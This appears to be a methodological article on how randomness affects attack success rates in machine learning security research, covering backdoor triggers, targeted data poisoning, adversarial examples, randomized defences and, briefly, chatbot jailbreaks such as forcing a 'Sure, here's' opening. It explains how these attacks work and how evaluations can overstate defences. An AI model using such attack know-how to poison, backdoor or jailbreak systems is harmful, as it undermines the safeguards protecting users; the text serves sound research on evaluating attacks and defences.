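# Summarising and Reporting Attack Success Rates When Machine Learning Experiments Are Random

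## What is an attack success rate, and where does chance enter it?

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which an attack on a machine learning model produces the outcome the attacker wants, under a stated rule for counting success. Researchers use it to judge how dangerous an attack is and how much a defence helps. Most experiments that measure it contain random steps, such as choosing which training images to tamper with or generating a chatbot's replies. Repeating the whole experiment with new random choices will therefore usually give a different rate.

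### Four kinds of attack

In a backdoor attack, an attacker corrupts a model during training so that it misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a street sign classifier that read a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever the sign carried a special sticker. In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the training images and changes their labels to the target class. The victim then trains the model as usual. The model learns to classify ordinary signs from the clean images, and learns from the altered ones that the trigger means "speed limit".

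Targeted poisoning also tampers with the training data, but the attacker adds nothing at test time and targets one chosen input. Suppose the attacker wants a system to classify one particular photograph of an airplane as a frog. In feature collision, the attacker makes small changes to pictures of frogs until the network's internal representation of them is very close to that of the airplane photograph. The frogs keep their correct label, and a model trained on them tends to classify the airplane as a frog too. Success can depend on the exact photograph. When Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) mirrored the target photograph in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, feature collision worked 7% of the time, compared with 92% in their baseline.

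To make an adversarial example, an attacker modifies an input until a finished model gets it wrong, without tampering with the model's training. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mention people whom a recognition system misidentified because of the glasses they wore. Glasses can also trigger a backdoor, so the two attacks are easy to confuse. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, used off-the-shelf sunglasses as a trigger, which worked because the model had learned to react to them from its training data. Adversarial glasses need a custom design because nobody has trained the model to react to them.

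A jailbreak is an attempt to get around the restrictions on what a chatbot or similar system will output. The attacker rewrites a request the system should refuse, such as one for help with a phishing website, perhaps by adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's". A judge, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, then decides whether the answer counts as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the attack success rate is normally the share of requests for which the attack succeeds, and that an attacker may get many tries at each request.

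### Counting success for a backdoor

For a backdoor, the ASR is the share of triggered test inputs that the trained model assigns to the attacker's target class. Write $f$ for the trained model, $T$ for the operation that adds the trigger, $t$ for the target class and $D_{\neq t}$ for the test inputs whose true class is something other than $t$. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_{\neq t}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\neq t}} \mathbf{1}[f(T(x)) = t],$$

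where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. If 930 of 1,000 triggered images end up in the target class, the ASR is 93%. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) gives the same quantity as a probability, for an input drawn at random from outside the target class. The fraction above is an estimate of that probability from a finite test set.

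Inputs that already belong to the target class stay out of the count because a correct answer on them would look like a successful attack. If they were counted, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would score 10% on ten classes of equal size. *BITE* (2022) and *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), both on text classifiers, state this exclusion, but others don't. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 backdoor defences, defines the ASR as backdoor activations divided by triggered inputs, without mentioning the target class. Wenger and colleagues count any poisoned test image that the model gives the target label. For models without a trigger, they report an ASR of about 10% over ten possible labels and a clean accuracy of 99 to 100%. One would expect that ASR if the target person's own photographs were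 counted, but the match doesn't prove that they were.

Even with the exclusion, the rate can be above zero without an attack. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) reports rates for a model trained on entirely clean labels, each computed over the 1,000 test images of a single source class. The model classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as "deer", but 6.1% of triggered dogs as "cat", because models confuse dogs with cats even without an attack. A 6% success rate for dogs and cats may therefore not reflect any effect of the attack.

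The rule for counting successes can also include a threshold. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), one of the earliest backdoor papers, counted a prediction only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85, on the grounds that a face recognition system at a locked door would require that much. As a control, the paper also reported the success rate with a wrong trigger, which should be 0%.

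Papers report clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly, next to the ASR. A model that answered "speed limit" to every picture would have an ASR of 100% but would be useless in practice. The attacker needs the model to look normal, so *BITE* treats clean accuracy as a measure of stealth. The ASR alone can therefore mislead. When Wenger and colleagues used earrings as a trigger and poisoned 40% of the training data, the attack reached an ASR of 80%, but clean accuracy dropped to 75%.

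### When one model gives only a yes or a no

A backdoored model yields a percentage on its own, because one can put the trigger on as many test images as one likes. Targeted poisoning offers no such thing. The attacker picked one airplane photograph, and the trained model either calls it a frog or it doesn't. The rate exists only over many runs, where a run is one complete repetition of the experiment, from the random choices at the start through training to the test. If $s_i$ is 1 when run $i$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, the rate over $N$ runs is

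$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i .$$

In each run, Schwarzschild and colleagues pick one of ten pre-trained models at random, then a target image, a class to take the poisons from and the individual images to alter. They craft the poisons, retrain the model on them and check its prediction for the target image. Their 92% for feature collision means 92 successes in 100 such runs.

They scored backdoor attacks the same way, with one triggered target image per run. Their 86% success rate for the clean-label backdoor attack therefore means that it succeeded in 86 runs out of 100. The formula in the previous section also gives a success rate, but there 86% would mean that a single model misread 86% of its triggered test images.

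### Where the random draws happen

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) treats any benchmark result as one realisation of a random variable, meaning one of the many values the same experiment could have produced. In an attack experiment, the random draws happen roughly in this order.

1. The trigger: which patch, object or phrase the attacker uses, and where it sits in the input.
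2. The target class, or in targeted poisoning the target input. Wenger and colleagues ran their attack against each of ten labels in turn so as not to depend on one choice.
3. The examples to poison, usually a random subset of the training data.
4. The initial weights, the numbers inside the network before training starts. If the victim fine-tunes an existing model, the choice of that model takes their place.
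5. The order of the data. Training works through the examples in small batches, and the computer shuffles them.
6. Augmentation, the random flips, crops and rotations that developers apply to training images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, adds further draws of a similar sort.
7. Hardware nondeterminism. Parallel processors can add up the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Bouthillier and colleagues measured this by training 200 times with every other source of randomness fixed.
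8. The test inputs, a finite sample from all the inputs the model might meet.
9. The sampled output. A language model typically picks each next word at random from a list of weighted candidates, so one prompt can bring a refusal now and compliance a minute later.
10. The judge, which can make mistakes and, if it is itself a language model, can rule differently on the same answer.

Hardly any experiment makes all ten. An image classifier's output is not sampled, and an attack on it is judged by comparing two labels. A jailbreak study on a finished chatbot makes only those from the test inputs onward, plus any random search inside the attack. For models trained from scratch, Bouthillier and colleagues would add the choice of settings such as the learning rate, because the search for good settings also involves chance.

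Researchers can fix most of these draws with a seed, the number that starts a random number generator and determines everything drawn from it. Schwarzschild and colleagues seeded the choice of target and base images so that every attack in their benchmark faced the same ones, which makes the comparison fairer. A seed makes a draw repeatable, but it is still one draw, and another seed might have given an easier target.

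### One set of numbers, two questions

Suppose a team repeats a backdoor attack five times, with new random draws each time, and tests each resulting model on triggered images. The success rates (invented for this example) are 92%, 88%, 85%, 81% and 54%. How successful is the attack?

A company that has installed the fifth model wants to know how often that model fails. The answer is about 54%, and the other four runs have no bearing on it. A researcher who wants to warn people about the method needs to know how often this attack procedure works on a new model. For that question, all five runs count equally, and their average of 80% is a reasonable answer.

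Statisticians call the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate, including what it averages over, the estimand. For the company it is $\mathrm{ASR}(f)$ with $f$ fixed. For the researcher it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\mathrm{ASR}(f_{\xi})\right],$$

the average over $\xi$, which stands for all the random choices that go into making a model. Bouthillier and colleagues define the expected performance of a learning procedure in just this way. One has to say what $\xi$ includes. An attacker who has already settled on a trigger wants the average over new trainings with that trigger, while someone comparing two attack methods probably wants new triggers in the average as well.

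The same distinction appears elsewhere in machine learning. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) distinguishes a model as an artifact from the procedure that created it, and provides 25 separately trained copies of the language model BERT so that others can study the procedure. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, makes a similar distinction for test questions. A score can describe how a model does on one fixed benchmark, or how it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty is larger in the second case, so two models may differ clearly on the benchmark but not on the population.

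Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates often use figures that estimate different things. They give the analogy of comparing three-year survival under an old medical treatment with two-year survival under a new one, which would be a mistake however many patients took part. The same problem would arise if one study reported its best model out of five and another reported the average of five.

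### Mean, median and the two kinds of spread

The same five rates are enough to introduce the statistics.

The mean is the sum divided by the number of runs, or 400 / 5 = 80%. The median is the middle value when the runs are sorted, here 85%. The one bad run pulls the mean five points below the median. Which one to report depends on what the reader needs to know.

The standard deviation measures how far individual runs lie from their mean. The distances are 12, 8, 5, 1 and −26 points, and their squares add up to 910. Dividing by four, one less than the number of runs, gives 227.5, and the square root of that is about 15 points.

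The standard error measures how far the mean would move if the team repeated the whole five-run study. For independent runs, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so 15.1 / √5, or about 6.7 points. Twenty runs with the same spread would halve the standard error, but the standard deviation would stay near 15 because more runs don't make the attack's results less variable.

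A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. For a 95% interval from five runs, the textbook method extends 2.78 standard errors to either side of the mean, which here gives roughly 61% to 99%. The 95% means that if many teams repeated the study and each computed its range this way, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true mean. This holds only if the runs are independent and their rates roughly follow a bell curve. The run at 54% casts some doubt on the bell curve.

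Papers often print a mean followed by ± and a second number, and the sign can stand for any of these. Wenger and colleagues report 69 ± 4% for the earrings on one network, where the 4 is a standard deviation over ten target labels. Schwarzschild and colleagues report 69.00 ± 4.62% for the hidden trigger backdoor attack, where the 4.62 is one standard error over 100 runs. Although the two entries look almost the same, the standard deviation between those 100 runs was about 46 points, because each run scored either 100% (success) or 0% (failure).

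## How much do backdoor and poisoning results change when the experiment is repeated?

Repeating a backdoor or poisoning experiment can change the attack success rate by less than one percentage point, or it can turn a success into a failure. The change depends on what the researchers redraw between runs and on the margin by which the attack succeeds. Most of the detailed measurements are from 2020 and 2021 and concern image classifiers. Of two more recent results, one from 2025 shows a lot of variation and one from 2026 shows very little.

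### Training again on the same poisons

The simplest way to repeat the experiment is to keep the same attack and target and only retrain the model. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) did this in *MetaPoison* for a targeted poisoning attack. The attacker wants the model to call one particular bird a dog, and may slightly alter some of the dog pictures in the training data. To choose the alterations, the attacker simulates two steps of training on the altered pictures, checks whether the model is closer to calling the bird a dog, and adjusts the pixels accordingly.

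The attacker doesn't know which initial weights or data order the victim's training will use. Huang and colleagues therefore crafted their poisons against 24 networks at different stages of training, and repeatedly restarted those networks from new random weights. Poisons crafted against a single network did not work on newly trained ones.

They ran their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. They picked one photograph of a bird and trained 72 networks, each with a different seed, at each of three poisoning levels: no poison, 0.5% of the images and 5% of the images. For each network they measured a margin, roughly the score of the strongest class other than "dog" minus the score of "dog". The attack succeeded if the margin was negative.

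Without poison, the margins settled at around +12 and the attack failed in all 72 networks. With 5% poison, they settled at around −6 and nearly every network classified the bird as a dog. With 0.5%, they stayed around zero, and the attack worked on some networks but not others, even though only their seeds differed. The margins also moved up and down during training, so stopping slightly earlier could have changed the outcome for some networks. Accuracy on ordinary images looked the same at all three levels, so the victim would not have noticed any of this.

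Crafting the poisons also involves chance. Huang and colleagues made six sets of 500 poisoned dog images to target the same bird image, each set with a different seed, and trained 300 networks on each set. The six distributions of margins overlapped almost perfectly, and each had about half its networks on either side of zero. The attack therefore succeeded in about half the training runs, and the choice of poison set hardly affected that rate. A team that trained only one network per set would have seen a few successes and a few failures, and might have concluded that some sets were better than others. The experiment covers only one bird, so crafting may matter more for other targets.

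In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) got a similarly mixed result from Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model for the customer without disclosing how. They uploaded a poisoned copy of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, and trained five models on it. The attack succeeded in one model, and in the other four the attacker's label only got into the model's top five guesses.

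### Choosing a different target

Huang and colleagues also attacked 20 airplane photographs, using frog images as the poisons each time. They trained several victim models per photograph (20 according to the text, 12 according to the figure caption). The success rate varied a lot between photographs, and they concluded that the particular image matters more than the pair of classes.

Their evidence on class pairs is weaker. They tested every combination of poison class and target class but trained only ten models for each, so each pair's success rate has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. They found that trucks were the hardest targets and frogs the easiest. This comparison is more reliable than any single pair's rate because it pools many combinations.

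Geiping and colleagues call poisoning "volatile" because success depends so much on the class pair and the target image. They add that even a fixed poisoned dataset may work only some of the time, because training is random too. Their evaluation on CIFAR-10 allows for both problems:

1. Draw ten settings, each with a random target class, poison class, target image and set of images to alter.
2. Craft one poisoned dataset for each setting.
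3. Train eight new networks on each dataset and record whether each one gives the target image the attacker's label.
4. Average the eight outcomes within each setting, then report the mean and standard error of the ten averages.

From those standard errors one can work out how much the settings differed. In one experiment the victim applied random crops and flips to the training images, which the attacker had not prepared for. The attack succeeded 32.5% of the time, with a standard error of 12.27 points. Multiplying by √10 gives a standard deviation of about 39 points between settings. If all ten settings had been equally hard, the luck of eight trainings each would have produced a standard deviation of only

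$$\sqrt{\frac{0.325 \times 0.675}{8}} \approx 0.17,$$

or 17 points. Some targets must therefore have been much easier than others. When the attacker did prepare for crops and flips, the success rate rose to 91.25% and the standard deviation between settings fell to about 19 points.

Another of their results shows the same thing on a smaller scale. They tested a rival attack, Bullseye Polytope, on a larger network, with ten targets and eight trainings per target. It succeeded in 3 of the 80 trainings (3.75%), with a standard error of 3.56 points. All three successes must have been on the same target, because three successes spread over two targets would have given a standard error of about 2.5 points. The attack therefore failed in every training on the other nine targets.

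On ImageNet, where training takes a lot of compute, Geiping and colleagues trained only one network per setting. A success rate of 80% there means that eight of ten attacks succeeded, and we can't tell whether the two failures came from hard targets or unlucky training runs.

Earlier papers could report less of this variation because they drew fewer targets. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials per experiment, and they list how many each earlier paper ran. The original paper on feature collision used 30 trials per experiment, mostly with frogs as poisons and airplanes as targets. The paper on convex polytope, an attack that surrounds the target's internal representation with those of several poisons, used 50 trials, all with ships and frogs as the class pair. Both papers used the same pre-trained models in every trial. The paper on the hidden trigger backdoor drew random class pairs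 but ran only ten trials on CIFAR-10.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also checked how much the choice of class pair mattered. Feature collision succeeded 80% of the time on its original pair and 92% on random pairs, and convex polytope succeeded 83% and 88% of the time. They write that success rates "change dramatically" under random sampling, which seems too strong for these numbers. The 12-point gap is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. The 5-point gap is about as large as its standard error, and two batches of 100 trials on the same classes would often differ by that much. Both attacks did worse on the original pair, so there is no sign that the earlier authors picked easy classes.

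### Choosing a different trigger or class for a backdoor

Backdoor studies disagree more than one might expect about how much results vary. When Wenger and colleagues used earrings as the trigger, the attack success rate had a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points across ten target labels.

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, found much more variation with a different kind of backdoor. The trigger is a small colourful patch that never appears in the training data. The attacker makes faint changes to some training images of the target class, chosen so that training on them pushes the network in the same direction as training on patched images with the wrong label would. Souri and colleagues compute the ASR over patched test images from a single source class.

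In one experiment, they drew a new random patch and a new pair of source and target classes for each of 24 runs, crafted new poisons and trained a new network. The mean ASR was 82.05%, with a standard error of 5.80 points. The standard deviation between runs follows from the number of runs:

$$5.80 \times \sqrt{24} \approx 28 \text{ points}.$$

Many runs must have fallen well outside 76% to 88%, the range a reader would expect for a new run if they mistook the 5.80 for the spread between runs. The runs can't follow a bell curve, since one standard deviation above the mean would be 110%. In a closely related experiment with a mean ASR of 85.27%, Souri and colleagues report that the ASR exceeded 95% in most trials, so the remaining trials must have averaged less than 76%. Souri and colleagues also say that the results range from almost complete success to low success.

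The 28 points combine the effects of the patch, the class pair and the training. The patch probably contributes little, because when Souri and colleagues used one fixed patch in the related experiment, the standard error was 5.90, almost the same as with random patches. This comparison assumes a similar number of runs in both experiments, but they state the number only for the random patches. They attribute the variation to the class pairs, because some classes contain large objects that can dominate the picture even when the patch is there. That sounds plausible, but they did not hold the class pair fixed and repeat only the training, so we don't know how much of the 28 points comes from the class pair and how much from the training.

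Schwarzschild and colleagues found that changing the patch had a much larger effect. The clean-label backdoor attack succeeded in 86% of trials with its original patch, but in only 2% when they replaced it with a patch from another attack, resized to fit. Souri and colleagues drew all their random patches from the same distribution and at the same size, so their result doesn't rule out that a very different patch would fail. Researchers who average over triggers therefore need to report which triggers they could have drawn.

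Some backdoors hardly vary. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (October 2026) reports that the ASR moved by less than half a percentage point across seeds for three attacks. The 28 points for Sleeper Agent is more than fifty times as large. This is partly because a new seed changes less than a new class pair does, but that can't fully explain the difference, since Huang and colleagues changed only the seeds at 0.5% poison and the outcome still flipped from one network to the next.

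### Why results vary most near the threshold

The margins in Huang and colleagues' experiment suggest an explanation. Suppose that the margin for a target image is $\mu$ on average and that new seeds scatter it around $\mu$ in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The attack succeeds when the margin is below zero, which happens with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

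where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. If $\mu$ is two standard deviations above zero, the attack succeeds about 2% of the time. If it is two below, the rate is about 98%. In both cases nearly every run agrees. At $\mu = 0$ the seed decides the outcome. More poison pushes $\mu$ down, so there is a range of poisoning rates in which the attack is just starting to work and repeated runs disagree.

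The same reasoning applies to a backdoor, except that every triggered test image has its own margin. If a new training run shifts all the margins by a small amount $\delta$ in the attacker's favour, the ASR rises by roughly $g(0)\,\delta$, where $g(0)$ is the density of images at the boundary. A very strong backdoor puts almost every image far past the boundary, so the shift changes few predictions. But if the model has only just learned the backdoor, many images are near the boundary and the same shift can move the ASR by tens of points.

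Arithmetic explains part of the pattern. A quantity that must lie between 0 and 1 and has mean $m$ can't have a standard deviation above $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$. This limit is 50 points at a mean ASR of 50%, 22 points at 95% and 10 points at 99%. Targeted poisoning always reaches the limit because each run scores either 0 or 1. A backdoor can stay far below it, since runs with a mean of 50% could in principle all score 50%. Stable results near 100% are therefore expected, and the spread between runs is more informative when the attack only partly succeeds.

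An attack's success rate can rise steeply with the number of poisons. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the clean-label backdoor attack with increasing numbers of poisons, enlarging the training set in step so that 1% of the data was always poisoned. In about 50 trials at each size, the attack succeeded 4% of the time with 200 poisons, 30% with 300, 68% with 400 and 92% with 500. The same attack could therefore be judged useless or very effective, depending on how many poisons were tested. More poisons don't always help, though. In the same experiment, the convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% with five poisons to 26% with 500.

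A 68% success rate could mean that randomness in training determines whether the attack works, or that the attack always works on 68% of targets and never on the rest. Huang and colleagues could attribute the variation to training because they used the same bird in every trial. Schwarzschild and colleagues drew a new target in every trial, so their curve combines the effects of training randomness and differences between targets.

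Souri and colleagues measured the spread at several strengths of one attack and after several defences, which allows a more direct test. All the figures are for CIFAR-10, and the defences were tested against the attack with 500 poisoned images.

| Condition | Mean ASR (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 poisoned images | 24.71 | 4.10 |
| 100 poisoned images | 49.76 | 6.21 |
| 250 poisoned images | 72.48 | 5.24 |
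| 400 poisoned images | 81.44 | 5.25 |
| 500 poisoned images | 85.27 | 5.90 |
| Spectral signatures (remove suspicious images, then retrain) | 37.17 | 10.10 |
| Activation clustering (remove suspicious images, then retrain) | 15.17 | 5.38 |
| Mixup (blend pairs of training images) | 69.75 | 10.77 |
| Differentially private training (limit and blur each image's influence) | 13.14 | 4.49 |
| STRIP (reject suspicious inputs at test time) | 62.68 | 4.90 |

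If the number of runs was the same throughout, the standard errors are directly comparable. The first five rows only partly support the threshold explanation. The largest standard error occurs at a mean of about 50%, as the explanation predicts, but the one at 85% is nearly as large. This is probably because each class pair has its own threshold. With 500 poisoned images, most pairs would be well past their thresholds but a few would not, so the average looks close to saturated even though some individual pairs are not. Predicting whether an attack will be stable therefore requires the ASR for a given trigger and class pair, not the average over many of them.

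The results for the defences fit the threshold explanation better. Spectral signatures and mixup both weaken the attack without stopping it, and both raise the standard error to over 10 points. Both change the training data, so they can move a backdoor that was well past its threshold back towards it. With STRIP, which only filters inputs to the trained network, the standard error falls slightly.

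The average ASR after activation clustering is only 15%, though the defence also lowers ordinary accuracy to 72%. If the ASR average also comes from 24 runs, the standard deviation is about 26 points, which means the ASR must have reached about 60% or more in at least one run. Someone who deploys the defence once could end up with that model. Variation after a defence is not limited to Sleeper Agent or to 2021. Abad and colleagues also repeated runs in their 2025 review of backdoor defences, and the ASR fluctuated for more than half of the defences.

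One older experiment looks like a counterexample, because its results were unstable even though the attacker used a lot of poison. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) trained small neural networks to tell handwritten ones from sevens. The attacker took random images of ones, labelled them as sevens and added them to the training data at a poisoning ratio of 0.5. They ran each configuration four times. The error rate on ones varied widely between runs with the same initial weights and batch size, and it also varied a lot when only the initial weights changed.

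The amount of poison may explain this. About half of the 13,007 clean training images show the digit 1. If the ratio refers to the whole training set, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the attacker added about as many mislabelled 1s as there were correctly labelled 1s. The network then had nearly equal evidence for both labels, which put it close to a threshold between them. The attack also picks its images at random, so two runs with the same ratio may have contained different poisons, and randomness in training may not account for all of the difference between them.

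Suya and colleagues removed the sources of the instability. They processed the whole dataset as a single batch, so batch order could not vary, and gave the attacker's and victim's networks the same initial weights. When they later let the victim start from ten different sets of weights that the attacker didn't know, the large variation returned. They think some initial weights already make a network prone to misclassifying ones, so that it needs less poison.

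### Why the same seed can produce a different model

Publishing seeds isn't enough to avoid this problem, because the trained network also depends on things that a seed doesn't control.

The hardest of these sources of randomness to remove is rounding on the graphics processors that train neural networks, which can add the same numbers in a different order each time. For example, a machine that keeps four digits might have to add 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1000, it rounds 1000.4 to 1000, and the second 0.4 is lost in the same way. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 1000.8, which it rounds to 1001.

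Real machines keep more digits, so the initial difference is tiny. But each of the thousands of training steps starts from the result of the previous one, so the difference can grow until two networks with the same seed disagree about some inputs. Bouthillier and colleagues isolated this effect in their 200 trainings. An attack with a margin of −6 would probably survive such a difference, but it could change the answer for Huang and colleagues' bird at 0.5% poison.

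Common machine learning libraries have settings that force a fixed order of operations, though these usually make the code run more slowly. Even then, a different processor or a new version of the software may compute the same sum differently. Geiping and colleagues, for example, ran their experiments on two types of graphics processor, and someone who reruns their code with the same seeds on a third type may not get the same networks.

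Reproducibility can also fail for more ordinary reasons. A program may use several random number generators but seed only one of them. A seed also fixes only the sequence of random numbers, not how the program uses them. If a defence removes one image or draws one extra random number, every later random choice can change, including the order of the training data. Two experiments with the same seed can then differ in almost all their random choices.

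Seeds are still useful for comparisons, and Geiping and colleagues reused the same ten settings for different methods. They tuned their attack on CIFAR-10 with one group of seeds and evaluated it with another. They advise other researchers to draw new targets so that the field doesn't end up designing attacks for those ten images.

Published results can differ even on a shared set of targets. Geiping and colleagues tested Witches' Brew on the 100 fixed scenarios of Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, and both papers report success rates for three networks. The rates match for two networks, at 45% and 8%, but for MobileNet-V2 Geiping and colleagues report 36% and Schwarzschild and colleagues report 25%. Neither paper explains the gap. It could come from a second round of training or from a change in the set-up, and we can't tell which from the seeds alone.

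## What is left to chance when the attacked model is already trained?

A finished model has fixed weights, so everyone who attacks it faces the same network. Chance still enters through the attacker's search, any noise the defence adds, the answers a language model samples and the judge that scores them. Most of these steps take little compute to repeat, so one study may allow the attacker a single try at each input and another several hundred, and both may report the result as an attack success rate.

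### Restarting the search for an adversarial example

An attacker making an adversarial example is usually allowed to change an image only slightly, for example by moving each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range. Common search methods start from the original image, or from a random point close to it, and improve it step by step. Searches from some starting points fail, so researchers often restart from new ones. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) describes random starting points as widely used and gives an example with 50 restarts.

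Researchers normally count an image as broken if any restart succeeds. If a single restart breaks image $i$ with probability $p_i$, then $R$ independent restarts break it with probability $1-(1-p_i)^R$. When $p_i$ is 5%, this probability is 40% after ten restarts and 92% after fifty. The ASR therefore rises with the number of restarts, even when the model and search method stay the same.

Counting an image as broken if any restart succeeds is sensible for an ordinary classifier. The classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, so an adversarial example that worked once will work again, and the attacker only needs one. A failed search doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, so the measured ASR is a lower bound on the share of images that an attacker with unlimited time could break. More restarts bring the measured ASR closer to that share, so two studies with different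 numbers of restarts can't be compared directly.

Papers in this field usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and the attack fails to break. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein tested 49 models without random components and found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but one case. The difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases.

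In the one exception, the original evaluation had used 180 restarts of a single attack and found a robust accuracy of 52.81%, against AutoAttack's 52.84%. Many restarts can match a more varied set of attacks, but they take much more computation. They also don't help when the search doesn't suit the model, because if $p_i$ is zero, it remains zero after any number of restarts. On another model, one of AutoAttack's four attacks left a robust accuracy of 89% and a different one left 0%.

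Even careful papers can be unclear about the number of tries. Croce and Hein mention five restarts for each of three attacks in their introduction, but in their detailed description, one of these attacks runs only once and the other two target nine wrong classes in turn.

AutoAttack became the basis of a public leaderboard, which lists each defence's robust accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known value (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). *RobustBench* (2020), which introduced the leaderboard, restricts the types of model that can be entered in order to keep out defences that make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust.

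### When the defence adds its own randomness

Some defences randomise the input on purpose. Diffusion-based purification adds noise to an image, then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before the image is classified. Ideally this also removes the attacker's changes. Because the noise is new each time, the same image can get the right label on one run and a wrong label on another.

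This makes the attacker's search harder, because a change that seems to help may only have met a lucky draw of noise. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation. At each step of the search, the attacker runs the defence several times on the same image and follows the average direction. If $f(x, r)$ is the model's output for image $x$ and noise $r$, the attacker works against

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_r\left[f(x,r)\right] \approx \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} f(x, r_h).$$

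*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this as the standard evaluation, but adds that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness when they measure robustness.

For randomised defences, Croce and Hein generally averaged over 20 draws at each step and reported the mean and standard deviation of five runs. They tested six defended models, three of them under two different limits on the attacker's changes, which made nine tests. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had claimed in all nine, and by more than 10 points in seven. For one defence, it fell from 47.6% to 9.92%, with a standard deviation of 0.03 points. They made the adversarial images for this defence once and reused them, so the 0.03 includes variation from the defence's noise but not from the attacker's search. A small standard deviation also doesn't show that an attack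 is strong, because the original evaluation could have been just as stable and still been almost 38 points too high.

The score also depends on how many times the defence runs on each finished adversarial image. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) reports three trials on the same 60 images. With one draw of noise per image, robust accuracy was 48%, 57% and 58%. With 50 draws combined into one prediction, it was 55%, 57% and 58%, and the standard deviation fell from 5.4 to 1.7 points. One image out of 60 is 1.7 points, so the gap between the best and worst trials shrank from six images to two.

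Combining draws reduces noise, but it also changes the classifier being measured. If an adversarial image fools the defence on 40% of single draws, 50 draws combined will still usually produce the correct label. In one test by Du and colleagues, robust accuracy rose from 55% to 62% when they went from one draw to 50. With their own stronger attack on the same defence, it fell from 46% to 43%. The evaluation should therefore use the same number of draws as the defence will use in practice.

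A study can also overstate an attack's success by checking the prediction after every step of the search and stopping at the first mistake. Suppose an image fools the defence on 1% of draws throughout a search of 100 steps. The chance of at least one mistake is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%, so the study would probably record a success that fails 99% of the time on a new draw. Du and colleagues warn about this and recommend saving the adversarial images and scoring them separately. When they reran an earlier attack and scored its images this way with 50 draws, they found a robust accuracy of 62%, compared with the 47% reported in the original paper. They also fixed problems in existing code, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole difference.

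Whether the 63% is a mistake depends on the attacker. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly needs it to be misclassified only once. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies this case. If a randomised classifier gets an image right with probability $p$, it gets it right $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$, which shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows unless $p$ is 1. A classifier with fixed noise gives the same answer every time, so repeating the image doesn't help the attacker.

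They tested this on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. As the number of tries grew, robust accuracy fell below that of a version with fixed noise, even with the original defence's 100 copies per vote.

Randomness can also make a defence look better than it is. Lucas and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 88% for a purification defence called DiffPure, but 67% when they used the same noise every time. They conclude that most of the protection comes from the cleaning step, not the randomness. The true protection is probably weaker still, since Du and colleagues measured 43% for the same defence, although the two tests may have differed in other settings.

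Averaging over a defence's noise takes a lot of computation, which limits current evaluations. A search with 100 steps and 20 draws per step runs the defence 2,000 times for each image. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses 20 draws and tests only a fixed subset of 512 images because of the computation required. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) also averages over the defence's noise, but leaves one competing defence out of this test because each evaluation of it takes three passes through a diffusion model.

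To save memory, some evaluations only approximate the direction of each step. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) questions such shortcuts, and also doubts that AutoAttack's version for random models is reliable on these defences. Du and colleagues used exact directions to reduce one defence's robust accuracy from the published 55% to 6%.

### Success within *k* attempts

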